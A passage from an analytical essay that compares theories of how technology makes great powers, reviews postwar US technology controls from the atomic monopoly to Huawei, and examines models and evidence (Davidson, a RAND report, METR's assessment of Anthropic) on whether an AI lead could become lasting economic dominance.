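*Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, argues that countries rise mainly by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies, which would make it less important who controls an invention. These technologies, such as electricity, improve for a long time and have uses in almost every industry. They raise productivity only after firms have redesigned their work around them, which can take decades.

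Ding argues against an older view, which George Modelski and William Thompson developed in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996). In their account, a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries. It earns monopoly profits while others are still trying to enter, and spends those profits on military power and further innovation.

| | Leading industries | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
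| When the largest gains come | Soon after the breakthrough | Decades later |
| What the rising country does best | Invents first and keeps others out | Adopts widely and effectively |
| Where productivity grows | In a few new industries | Across much of the economy |
| Which people matter most | Leading inventors and firms | Large numbers of ordinary engineers |

Ding tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain gained most from using machinery in many trades, which happened on a large scale only in the early nineteenth century. Ding credits Britain's wide supply of mechanics and practical engineers, whereas France was better at training a scientific elite.

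The second case, from about 1870 to 1914, is the most useful for distinguishing between the theories. Germany dominated synthetic dyes and was very strong in electrical equipment, so if leading industries were decisive, it would have been likelier than the United States to replace Britain as the most productive economy. But the United States replaced Britain. Ding argues that this was because American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries, helped by colleges that trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. In the third case, Japan led in important electronics industries in the late twentieth century but did not overtake the United States, which Ding argues was better at spreading computing through its economy.

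Three cases are too few to be conclusive, especially as researchers have to decide which technologies counted as general-purpose and when their effects began. Ding supports the historical work with a statistical comparison of more recent data, in which countries with more capacity to train software engineers tended to adopt computers more widely.

### How the theories fit the four cases

Britain's experience with machinery mostly supports Ding. Parliament tried to protect Britain's monopoly on the machines, but foreigners got them anyway, and Britain's share of world manufacturing still kept rising. Nuvolari and colleagues describe France as internationally prominent in science at the time, and cite the economic historian Joel Mokyr's view that England's advantage lay in combining science with engineering skill. But cotton goods made up nearly half of British exports by the 1830s, so one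 leading industry did bring in a great deal of money.

German chemistry is a clearer example of a monopoly that did not make its owner the leading economy. On Maddison's figures, German output per person in 1913 was 26% below Britain's and 31% below that of the United States. But this comparison overstates the support for Ding's theory, because Germany had started from further behind. Between 1870 and 1913 its output per person grew by 1.61% a year, nearly as fast as America's 1.82% and well ahead of Britain's 1.01%. Much of the American economy's faster growth came from its population, which more than doubled in the same period for reasons neither theory explains.

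Ding's theory is also about how countries grow powerful over decades, but a monopoly that adds little to long-term growth can still be a strong weapon in a crisis. Dyes were a small part of the German economy, but American mills struggled without them. Britain could isolate Germany because it owned the cables, regardless of how well British firms used the telegraph. The theory of leading industries is therefore a better guide to where chokepoints will appear, though Japan's case shows that a chokepoint need not involve a new technology.

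Diffusion mattered more when these conflicts lasted a long time. The United States began with poor technology but could replace German dyes because its large industrial economy had chemists, capital and customers. Its control of oil failed to win the concession it wanted from Japan, and it later defeated Japan with ships, aircraft and fuel from industries across the country.

If AI follows the same pattern, a country with the best models could threaten others as long as they had no good substitute. But its lasting gains would depend on how well ordinary firms and public services used the technology. Export controls would protect those gains only if they slowed adoption abroad, which a shortage of chips could do more easily than a ban on exporting model weights.

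## What did control of key technologies buy after 1945?

After 1945, the United States had more technology to withhold than any other country, and it withheld some from enemies, allies and commercial competitors. This delayed several of its targets by years but won almost no concessions from adversaries. Friendly countries conceded more often, particularly if they also relied on the United States for defence or export markets, though in 1982 they jointly defied it.

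| What a government controlled | What it wanted | How others responded | How long the control lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945–1949 | Soviet concessions on Europe and atomic weapons | Stalin built a bomb | Four years |
| Atomic secrets withheld from Britain, 1946–1958 | To keep them in the United States | Britain built its own bombs | 12 years |
| Technology for the Soviet bloc, 1949–1994 | To keep Soviet forces behind | Spying and smuggling | More than 40 years, with leaks |
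| Pipeline equipment, 1981–1982 | To delay a Soviet gas pipeline | Allies told their firms to deliver | Less than 11 months |
| Access to the American market, from 1986 | Changes in Japan's chip trade | Japan agreed, then complied slowly | Target met in 1992 |
| GPS | A military advantage | Europe, Russia and China paid for their own systems | At least a decade |
| Strong encryption, 1990s | To read foreign messages | Free software and foreign products | Until about 2000 |
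| Chips and software for Huawei, from 2019 | To weaken Huawei and remove it from allied networks | Some allies agreed, and Huawei found substitutes | Continuing, with leaks |

### The atomic monopoly

According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the United States was the only country with atomic weapons from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with in talks about postwar Europe. The historians Craig and Radchenko argue that Stalin's policy at first hardened instead, according to a Times Higher Education review of their book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere, but Stalin wanted his own bomb and refused.

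Spies had given the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb, which its own first bomb closely copied. The Soviet programme did not need continuing American supplies, so Washington had nothing to cut off. It could only threaten war, and few people believed it would destroy Soviet cities over who governed Poland. The American army had also shrunk from more than eight million soldiers to fewer than two million in nine months, according to *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* from American Foreign Relations. Stalin had little reason to make concessions to avoid an attack by a country so tired of fighting. The American nuclear monopoly may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but deterring an attack is different from winning concessions.

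Washington had more leverage over Britain, which wanted American help. British scientists had worked on the first bombs, but in 1946 Congress banned sharing atomic secrets with any country. In January 1948 Britain gave up its wartime right to veto American use of the bomb and let the United States take more of the uranium from the Belgian Congo. In return, Britain got a limited exchange of information.

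Britain meanwhile built its own weapons, testing an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957. Close cooperation resumed in July 1958, after Congress allowed sharing with allies that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. *AI has granted America vast new powers*, an Economist article in The Straits Times, links the change to Britain's own technology, and the law's "substantial progress" condition supports that. The launch of the first Soviet satellite, Sputnik, had also made Washington keener on allied help.

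### What CoCom delayed

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used an informal body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), to agree on what not to sell to the Soviet bloc. They wanted to keep Soviet weapons less advanced than their own and did not offer to lift the controls in return for any particular concession.

The Soviet Union was about 5 to 10 years behind the West in most technologies with both civilian and military uses in the mid-1980s, according to *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 study by the US National Academies. CoCom's export controls were only part of the reason, because the Soviet economy was also bad at innovation outside the armed forces. The Soviet bloc still obtained a great deal of controlled technology. Soviet documents that French intelligence acquired in 1981 recorded more than 3,500 successful requests for specific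 Western hardware and papers between 1976 and 1980. About 70% of what Soviet agents targeted and acquired was under some form of export control.

The National Academies panel thought the Soviets usually gained little by trying to copy an advanced chip. A few machines for making chips or precision parts could help them much more, because a factory could use them to make many other things. The panel also thought it was impractical to control goods that companies made and sold in huge numbers, such as some personal computers and memory chips.

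Refusing to sell to the Soviet bloc cost the United States little directly, because the bloc bought less than 1% of American exports. Stopping other countries from passing goods on to the bloc cost much more. Exporters needed prior approval for about 40% of American non-military manufactured exports in 1985, and 90% of individual licence applications were for sales to non-communist countries. In one study's survey of 170 companies, 52% reported losing sales mainly because of the controls. The study estimated the total cost at 188,000 jobs and $9 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*.

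### The pipeline that allies refused to stop

CoCom worked as long as its members agreed about the threat. They stopped agreeing in December 1981, when Poland's communist government imposed martial law and President Reagan responded by banning sales of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union.

European companies were supplying equipment, much of it using American technology, for a new gas pipeline from Siberia. Western Europe expected the pipeline to help raise its imports of Soviet gas from 25.5 billion cubic metres in 1980 to nearly 54 billion by 1988. Some American officials feared that Moscow could then threaten to cut off the gas. European governments wanted the gas and the work, since orders for this and other Soviet pipelines might total $10 billion to $15 billion in the first half of the 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

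In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms that used American technology under licence. Nephew (2019) recounts in *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* that the companies at first prepared to comply. Then the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said it was wrong for one very powerful country to prevent firms from fulfilling existing contracts. One after another, European governments ordered their companies to deliver, and France threatened to take over the French branch of the American manufacturer Dresser to make sure it did.

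The United States punished the companies by banning them from American trade. The ban also hurt the American firms that did business with them, and members of Congress began drafting a law to reverse it. Reagan dropped the sanctions on 13 November, and Britain and France made clear that they had given nothing in return.

Nephew blames part of the failure on Washington's reluctance to bear costs itself. Reagan would not stop American farmers from selling grain to the Soviet Union. He had also persuaded Japan to make Komatsu give up a contract for pipelaying machines, but ten days later the Commerce Department licensed Komatsu's American competitor, Caterpillar, for the same export.

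Companies may be easier to coerce than governments, but in 1982 the governments made the decision for the companies. The Dutch government did not do this when Washington pressed it over ASML's sales to China. The Dutch government faced the demand largely alone, and ASML had no substitute for its American components. In 1982, by contrast, the French company Alsthom-Atlantique already knew how to make the most important American turbine parts because it had a licence from General Electric.

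### Why Japan gave in over chips

Japan led the United States in memory chips but still made most of the concessions in their semiconductor trade dispute. Japanese companies' share of the market for DRAMs, the standard memory chips in computers, rose from under 30% in 1978 to about 75% in 1986, while the American share fell from 70% to 20% (Irwin 1996, *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*). American chipmakers accused their Japanese competitors of selling below cost and of shutting them out of Japan, where American companies had only 11% of sales.

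The American armed forces needed advanced chips too. The Defense Science Board (1987), a panel of outside advisers, examined the military's growing dependence on foreign suppliers in a report to the defence secretary. It warned that America's ability to field superior weapons "may soon be dangerously diminished" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports*). The Japanese politician Shintaro Ishihara saw an opportunity in this dependence. In an interview with Time (*Teaching Japan to Say No*), he defended his suggestion that Japan could change the world balance of power by selling advanced chips to the Soviet Union.

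Japan's government never made that threat. In 1986 it promised to stop its companies from selling chips abroad too cheaply. In a secret letter, it also welcomed the American chip industry's expectation that foreign companies would have slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years. The letter, *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), did not guarantee that share. In April 1987, Reagan accused Japan of breaking the agreement and imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. The foreign share reached 20.2% at the end of 1992.

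Irwin argues that Japan accepted the 1986 agreement to avoid American trade penalties that were about to take effect. Others stress Japan's reliance on American troops and nuclear weapons. Two analysts quoted in CNN's *The US won a trade war against Japan* (2019) thought that political and economic dependence had left Japan with little bargaining power. In The Japan Times' *High time Japan said no* (2000), the political scientist Chalmers Johnson also linked the security treaty to American trade policy. But Wampler (1998) notes in *Power and Prosperity* that some critics believed Washington was lenient on Japanese trade to protect the alliance. Fear of tariffs better explains Japan's concessions in 1986, though military dependence may explain why Japan never tried to use its own leverage.

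The agreement helped American chipmakers less than they had hoped. To raise prices, Japan's trade ministry told Japanese chipmakers to export fewer chips, and they reportedly made $1.2 billion in profit on one type of DRAM in 1988. American computer makers paid more for chips, and South Korean companies entered the market faster. Most of the American firms that had stopped making DRAMs never resumed. Irwin credits the American industry's recovery mainly to its move into processors and other specialised chips, and the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Looking back 20 years to learn lessons from the U.S.-Japan chip war* also gives innovation more credit than the trade agreements.

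### GPS and its rivals

For years, the United States deliberately made its satellite navigation system, GPS, less accurate for civilians, who could fix their position only to within about 100 metres. President Clinton ended this in May 2000, but the armed forces kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility alone led other governments to spend a combined tens of billions of dollars on alternatives.

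Russia had let its own satellite navigation system, GLONASS, decay to a handful of working satellites by 2001. It spent roughly $5 billion over the next decade to restore worldwide coverage, which it achieved in 2011. The European Union approved Galileo in 2002 and started service in December 2016, after spending about €10 billion. China launched its first BeiDou satellites in 2000 and completed the worldwide system in 2020, at an estimated cost of $10 billion.

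In 2001, the United States tried to talk its allies out of building Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS. Three years later it accepted the project in return for a change to the planned signal, so that American forces could jam Galileo on a battlefield without jamming their own system. The concession was useful but did not preserve the GPS monopoly. GPS is still free and popular, but most phones now use several systems at once, so losing GPS would do much less harm than in 2000. Even so, the governments that built alternatives needed between 10 and 20 years to protect themselves against an obvious danger.

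### Why encryption controls collapsed

In the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Many American companies sold weakened products to foreigners, while others left foreign markets, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank. A typical export version used a 40-bit secret key to protect messages, while the domestic version used a 128-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so the domestic version was about 3 × 10^26 (2^88) times harder to break by guessing. In 1997, a Californian student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

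The weaker encryption in exported products probably helped American intelligence agencies read foreign messages for a few years. But strong encryption was easy to copy. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Supporters later printed its code in books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers.

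The Atlantic Council gives three reasons for the collapse of US export controls on encryption. Free software made the controls hard to enforce, European countries acting together put competitive pressure on American firms, and businesses wanted secure products. Washington had lifted most of the restrictions by 2000, but many websites and browsers still supported the weak encryption. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make them use the old, breakable keys.

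### What Huawei lost and regained

In May 2019, the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, without a licence. Huawei had bought about $11 billion of American goods the year before. Washington wanted to hold the company back and to persuade allies to keep it out of their new 5G phone networks.

The United States changed Britain's decision on Huawei by making the company's equipment worse. Britain at first refused to exclude Huawei, and in January 2020 it allowed the company to supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. In May, the United States extended its ban to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools, which cut the company off from TSMC that September. British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for Huawei's future equipment. In July the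 government ordered phone companies to remove Huawei from 5G networks by the end of 2027. It expected this to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

The ban hurt Huawei, whose annual reports show revenue falling from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, a drop of 29%, partly because it had sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor. By 2024 revenue was back to 862 billion yuan, about 3% below the 2020 peak without adjusting for inflation. In August 2023 Huawei launched a phone with an advanced processor made by the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, but SMIC's process was still a generation behind the one TSMC had used for Huawei in 2020.

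Recovery was expensive for Huawei. It raised its annual research and development spending from 132 billion yuan in 2019 to 180 billion in 2024, and it had to write an operating system to replace Google's Android. The United States lost sales and set aside nearly $5 billion to help small American phone companies replace Chinese equipment. Many poorer countries kept buying from Huawei. The ban also gave the company a strong reason to help build a Chinese chip industry, which it now supplies with designs for AI chips.

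### Which cases resemble AI?

Control lasted longest when the technology was hard to copy, few countries could supply it, and users needed a steady flow of new goods or services.

| Technology | How hard to copy | Number of suppliers | Did users need continuing supply? | Closest part of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Hard, but possible in four years | One, then two | No | Secret military or cyber abilities |
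| CoCom's manufacturing equipment | Hard | Several allied countries | For parts and new models | Chipmaking machines |
| Pipeline turbines | Allies could make key parts | Several | For parts | Equipment that allies can make |
| Memory chips in the 1980s | Hard at first | Several, mostly Japanese | For new products | Memory for AI chips |
| GPS | Expensive and slow | One reliable worldwide system until 2011 | Yes, constantly | Hosted models |
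| Encryption | Almost free | Many | No | Open-weight models |
| Huawei's advanced chips | Very hard | Very few | For new products | AI chips |

Today's controls on chips and chipmaking machines most closely resemble CoCom and the Huawei ban. As with CoCom, smugglers can get some of the products out, but reproducing the factories is much harder. China is a far stronger target than the Soviet Union was. It has a large commercial electronics industry, buys much more from the West and can retaliate by restricting metal exports. The Soviet case may therefore understate how much export controls on China will hurt Western economies and overstate how long the controls will last. The Huawei case fits better, but Huawei could survive on phones and network equipment that were slightly out of date. A developer of frontier models has more to lose from slower chips because it needs so many of them.

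Hosted AI models resemble GPS because a foreign government can interrupt the service at any time. The June 2026 order gave other countries the same reason to build alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski think American assurances are even less credible for AI, because private companies own the models and must answer to shareholders and creditors as well as Washington. But customers of a hosted model can already choose among several companies or run an open model, while GPS users in 2000 had no good alternative. A frontier model can also fall behind within months, while a navigation system stays useful for years, so a government that wanted its own model would have to keep paying for new ones.

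GPS was also harder than AI to use against one country, because satellites broadcast to everyone in a region, while an AI company can treat each customer differently. The Straits Times article predicts a hierarchy of access like the one for fighter aircraft, in which the United States kept the F-22 for itself and sold allies the F-35. Such a hierarchy might not last. In the 1990s, foreign customers offered weakened encryption products turned to better alternatives once they could get them.

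Open-weight models are the closest match to encryption, because both are easy to copy. But a large model needs expensive chips to run, while encryption works on an ordinary computer. The United States has perhaps 15 times as much computing power as Europe, according to the Straits Times article. A good encryption method can also stay secure for decades, whereas an open-weight model goes out of date, and its users depend on some developer being willing and able to train the next one.

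The atomic bomb is less like an AI product than like a secret ability to break into other countries' computers, which a government could use without selling anything. A monopoly on that ability might be more useful in peacetime than the atomic monopoly was, for as long as it stayed secret. The bomb was too destructive to use in an ordinary dispute, but a government can spy on or disrupt another country's systems a little at a time and deny it.

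## Could a lead in AI become lasting economic dominance?

Other countries eventually copied or replaced most of the technologies that earlier leaders controlled. AI could break this pattern if it made the leading country's economy grow ever faster while others could not copy the leader's methods. Economists have shown how this might happen, and AI is already speeding up AI research at one leading company. But there is little sign so far that American models are increasing their lead over Chinese ones, and most economists expect AI to raise growth by much less than lasting dominance would require.

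### How a small lead could grow

Two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here includes robots that can do physical work, could let a larger economy grow faster than a smaller one. Today a country cannot quickly turn income into more workers. With AGI, it could spend income on chips and robots, which would earn more income to spend on more chips and robots.

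Davidson's simplest version leaves out trade and copying. An economy's output after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k measures how strongly size speeds up growth. At any moment, the growth rate is k times current output. Suppose two blocs start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 1/1200. The larger bloc first grows by 5% a year and the smaller by 3.3%.

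| Year | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Ratio | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 2 | 67% |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 3 | 75% |
| 19 | 1,200 | 109 | 11 | 92% |

By year 19 the larger bloc is growing 100% a year. At year 20 the formula gives an infinite output, so it must stop applying before then. The smaller bloc's output almost triples, but its share of the total falls from 40% to 8%.

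### Would trade prevent this?

Countries that trade freely behave more like one economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any member. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading, the countries that produce the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or bloc must produce more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

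He thinks the United States could reach about 70% of world output if AI raised its share as much as the industrial revolution raised Britain's, which he estimates grew eightfold. Maddison's estimates show a smaller rise, with Britain's share roughly tripling between 1700 and 1870. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose by the same factor as Britain's did in that period, the United States would reach only about 52%.

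A bloc has an easier task, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. China would have to grow much more or attract many partners. Davidson thinks China could still pass 50% of world output if it led in AI, especially if the most powerful systems required enormous industrial construction.

But no country makes everything it needs. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more of the best chips. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that started with more than half of world output would still have more than half, so it would remain on course to outgrow the others. He thinks a leader would more likely reduce its dependence on trade gradually.

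Even so, the delay could be long. In Davidson's formula, growth depends on size, so if both blocs shrank to a third of their size and did not quickly recover, every later stage would take three times as long, and the ratio of 2 would arrive in year 30 instead of year 10. Davidson replies that growth might already be so fast that the leader would recover within weeks. That may be true if output is doubling every few weeks, but it would not persuade a government whose economy was growing by 5% a year.

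Some members of a bloc could also turn on the others. If 51 of 100 equal members can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may refuse to take part. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. American allies have had less reason to rely on shared values since Washington's cut-off of June 2026.

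### Could followers copy fast enough?

Davidson finds the most convincing objection to be that other countries could copy the leader. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed. AI companies reveal useful information even when they try not to. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that answers improved as the model used more computing power on each question, which helped others build similar models.

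The leader's own companies would also spread the technology. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, and advanced AI would be most valuable when combined with them. Davidson imagines an American AI system directing workers in an existing German factory to build robots. If several American companies competed to sell that service, the German factory owner might keep most of the profit. The robots would be in Germany too, where they could build more robots.

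The US government could ban such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and Chinese competitors might take their customers. Davidson therefore expects a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world only if it makes a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies extend today's chip controls to hold back authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try to stop the technology from spreading.

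Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks this overrates copying. His *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) used historical analogies to argue that a country or project could gain a decisive lead even if AI improved gradually. He has since told Davidson that engineers take apart and copy a foreign product at human speed. If the leader's AI made progress 100 times faster than people, a copy that took six months would be out of date by 50 years of progress at today's pace. Spying would also get harder, because AI systems inside a data centre would know the important secrets and few people would.

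Davidson answered that followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying as much as inventing. The disagreement then depends on how good the follower's AI would be. Kokotajlo expects a model six months behind to be far too slow during a period of explosive progress. Davidson accepts this is possible but expects software progress to slow eventually. If building new factories and robots took many years after that, followers would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the factories to follow so quickly that the leader would already control more than half of the useful machinery.

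The measured gap between open and closed models is now three or four months. That would be a very large lead in Kokotajlo's scenario, but at the present pace of progress, followers still have models that can do much of the same work.

Even a huge lead might not be permanent, because the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology, and others could then catch up. Davidson suggests the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. He is unsure whether a country with 60% of the world economy could take more than 60% of those resources.

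A single company could also outgrow the world, although Davidson thinks this is unlikely. If it had $1 trillion of robots and factories that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. In that case, the leading country's government could lose out too.

### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

Davidson's argument starts with the size of whole economies. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, instead follows three gaps between a leader and a follower. The two differ in how good their AI is (the technology gap), how much they use it (the deployment gap), and the chips, data centres and energy they have to run it (the hardware gap). The leader has a decisive economic advantage when these gaps widen one another faster than copying and competition can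 close them.

The leader begins with a head start of between three months and two years. After that fades, the gaps change as follows:

change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × gap in AI actually running

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap − any hardware bottleneck

change in hardware gap = μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

| Symbol | What it measures | Values tested |
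|---|---|---|
| λx | How the technology gap grows or shrinks by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap shrinks by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap shrinks by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much running more AI helps to improve it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income leads to more hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

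A negative λ means that a gap closes by itself. At −0.14, for example, the technology gap halves about every five years. A positive λx means that a lead in AI grows, because the leader uses its better models to build even better ones. Writers on AI call this an intelligence explosion.

A lead can also grow without one. When hardware is plentiful, the gaps widen if

βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of a feedback loop in which better AI leads to wider use, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI. The right side is the strength of the forces closing the gaps. When both λ values are negative, their product is positive, so a weak loop is not enough to make the lead grow. If λx is positive, the right side is negative and the lead always grows.

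When hardware is scarce, the leader cannot use more AI just because its models are better. It has to buy more hardware first, so the condition becomes

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Here the leader spends its extra income on hardware, which lets it run more AI, learn more and earn more.

Sytsma illustrates the model with four sets of values, which give these results:

| Example | βρ | λxλz | Hardware plentiful | βμ | λx(λh + μ) | Hardware scarce |
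|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.0625 | Lead shrinks | 0.0005 | 0.06 | Lead shrinks |
| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Lead grows | 0.01 | 0.015 | Lead shrinks |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | Lead grows | 0.09 | 0.02 | Lead grows |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 | −0.01 | Lead grows | 0.015 | 0.005 | Lead grows |

A hardware shortage can protect a follower, as in the "stable gap" case. The leader would pull away if it could run as much AI as it wanted, but it earns too little from its lead to build the necessary hardware. In the "development flywheel" case, the technology gap would halve every three and a half years by itself, but use improves the AI so strongly that the lead grows even during a chip shortage, though more slowly.

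### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values chosen at random from the ranges above. In about 21% of runs, the conditions favoured the follower and the lead shrank. In another 28%, the lead grew, but so slowly that the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years. In the remaining 51%, the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years. That would require its economy to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's every year.

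A longer head start hardly changed how often the lead grew, but it made large gaps more common. The share of runs that reached the hundredfold gap rose from 39% with a three-month head start and slow investment to 62% with a two-year head start and fast investment.

Self-accelerating AI progress occurred in 1,942 (96%) of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap. In the rest, the gap came mainly from reinvesting income in hardware (80 runs) or learning from wider use (two runs).

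These results depend on the range of values Sytsma assumed, so they are not probabilities. The 51% figure is the share of the 4,000 runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Because λx was drawn at random from −0.30 to 0.50, it was positive in about 2,500 runs (62.5%), which therefore assumed self-acceleration from the start. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest.

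A reader can use these two figures to replace Sytsma's assumption with another. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of self-acceleration, and accepted everything else in the model, would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13%:

0.10 × 78% + 0.90 × 5.5% ≈ 13%

Sytsma's upper limit for λx also comes from a rough calculation. It starts with AI software improving at a rate of about 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale, which means doubling every six months. Sytsma supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast, that half of the improvement matters to the economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the gain after others have copied the rest:

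0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

The quarter is a guess. The calculation also estimates how fast a gap would grow, but λx measures how much a larger gap speeds up its own growth. A leader could widen the gap every year by improving its AI faster than its rival, even if the difference between their rates of improvement never increased.

### Intervening at a fivefold gap

Sytsma also tested what would happen if the follower acted once the leader was five times richer. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows the leader's construction of new capacity. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower works with other countries to limit use of the leader's AI through technical standards, government purchasing rules and similar measures. The results below are for runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap.

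| Policy | Strength | Gap avoided with self-accelerating AI | Gap avoided without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When AI progress accelerated itself, even strong denial usually delayed the hundredfold gap by only about a year. If the follower began denial much earlier, it prevented the gap in about a quarter of these runs. In the slower cases, denial interrupted several steps of the feedback loop at once and often brought the lead back under control. These figures come from only about 80 runs.

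Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs with self-accelerating AI, but force mattered a great deal in the slower runs, where moving from weak to strong denial at the same fivefold gap raised the success rate from 30% to 93%.

The test assumes that the follower can impose these policies and that the leader does not retaliate. A follower with one-fifth of the leader's income might struggle to impose them or to prevent retaliation.

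### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The best evidence on self-acceleration comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff there. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

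The speed is very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered any speed from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate plausible. The tests cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that its newest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence about the company as a whole.

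Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did not want to help other developers speed up. METR's staff also disagreed about some of the findings, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

People still direct the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part and found no evidence of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months. But its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

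METR's findings are strong evidence that better AI can speed up AI research, but weaker evidence for a positive λx, which requires the leader to speed up more than its rivals and to speed up further as its lead grows. Putting METR's doubling into Sytsma's calculation gives about 0.17 instead of 0.5, and even that assumes the leader keeps a quarter of the gain. If Chinese companies can use AI to speed up their research just as much, the leader keeps none of the gain.

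Anthropic may be speeding up more than its competitors. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the old rate, but the figure falls to 1.4 times when METR includes every developer's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also offered explanations that don't involve a growing lead, such as other companies training their models more closely for benchmarks.

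The best Chinese models are only slightly behind the best American ones, and their delay on general tests stayed about the same during 2026. This is evidence against rapid divergence so far, since the delay should be growing if American companies' lead were already strongly reinforcing itself. But if progress is speeding up, the difference in ability can grow even while the delay stays the same.

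Comparisons of released models could also miss a gap widening inside the laboratories. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's progress could look like a single jump in ability if only its released models are counted, but its unreleased models make a lasting acceleration much clearer.

### How much growth do economists expect?

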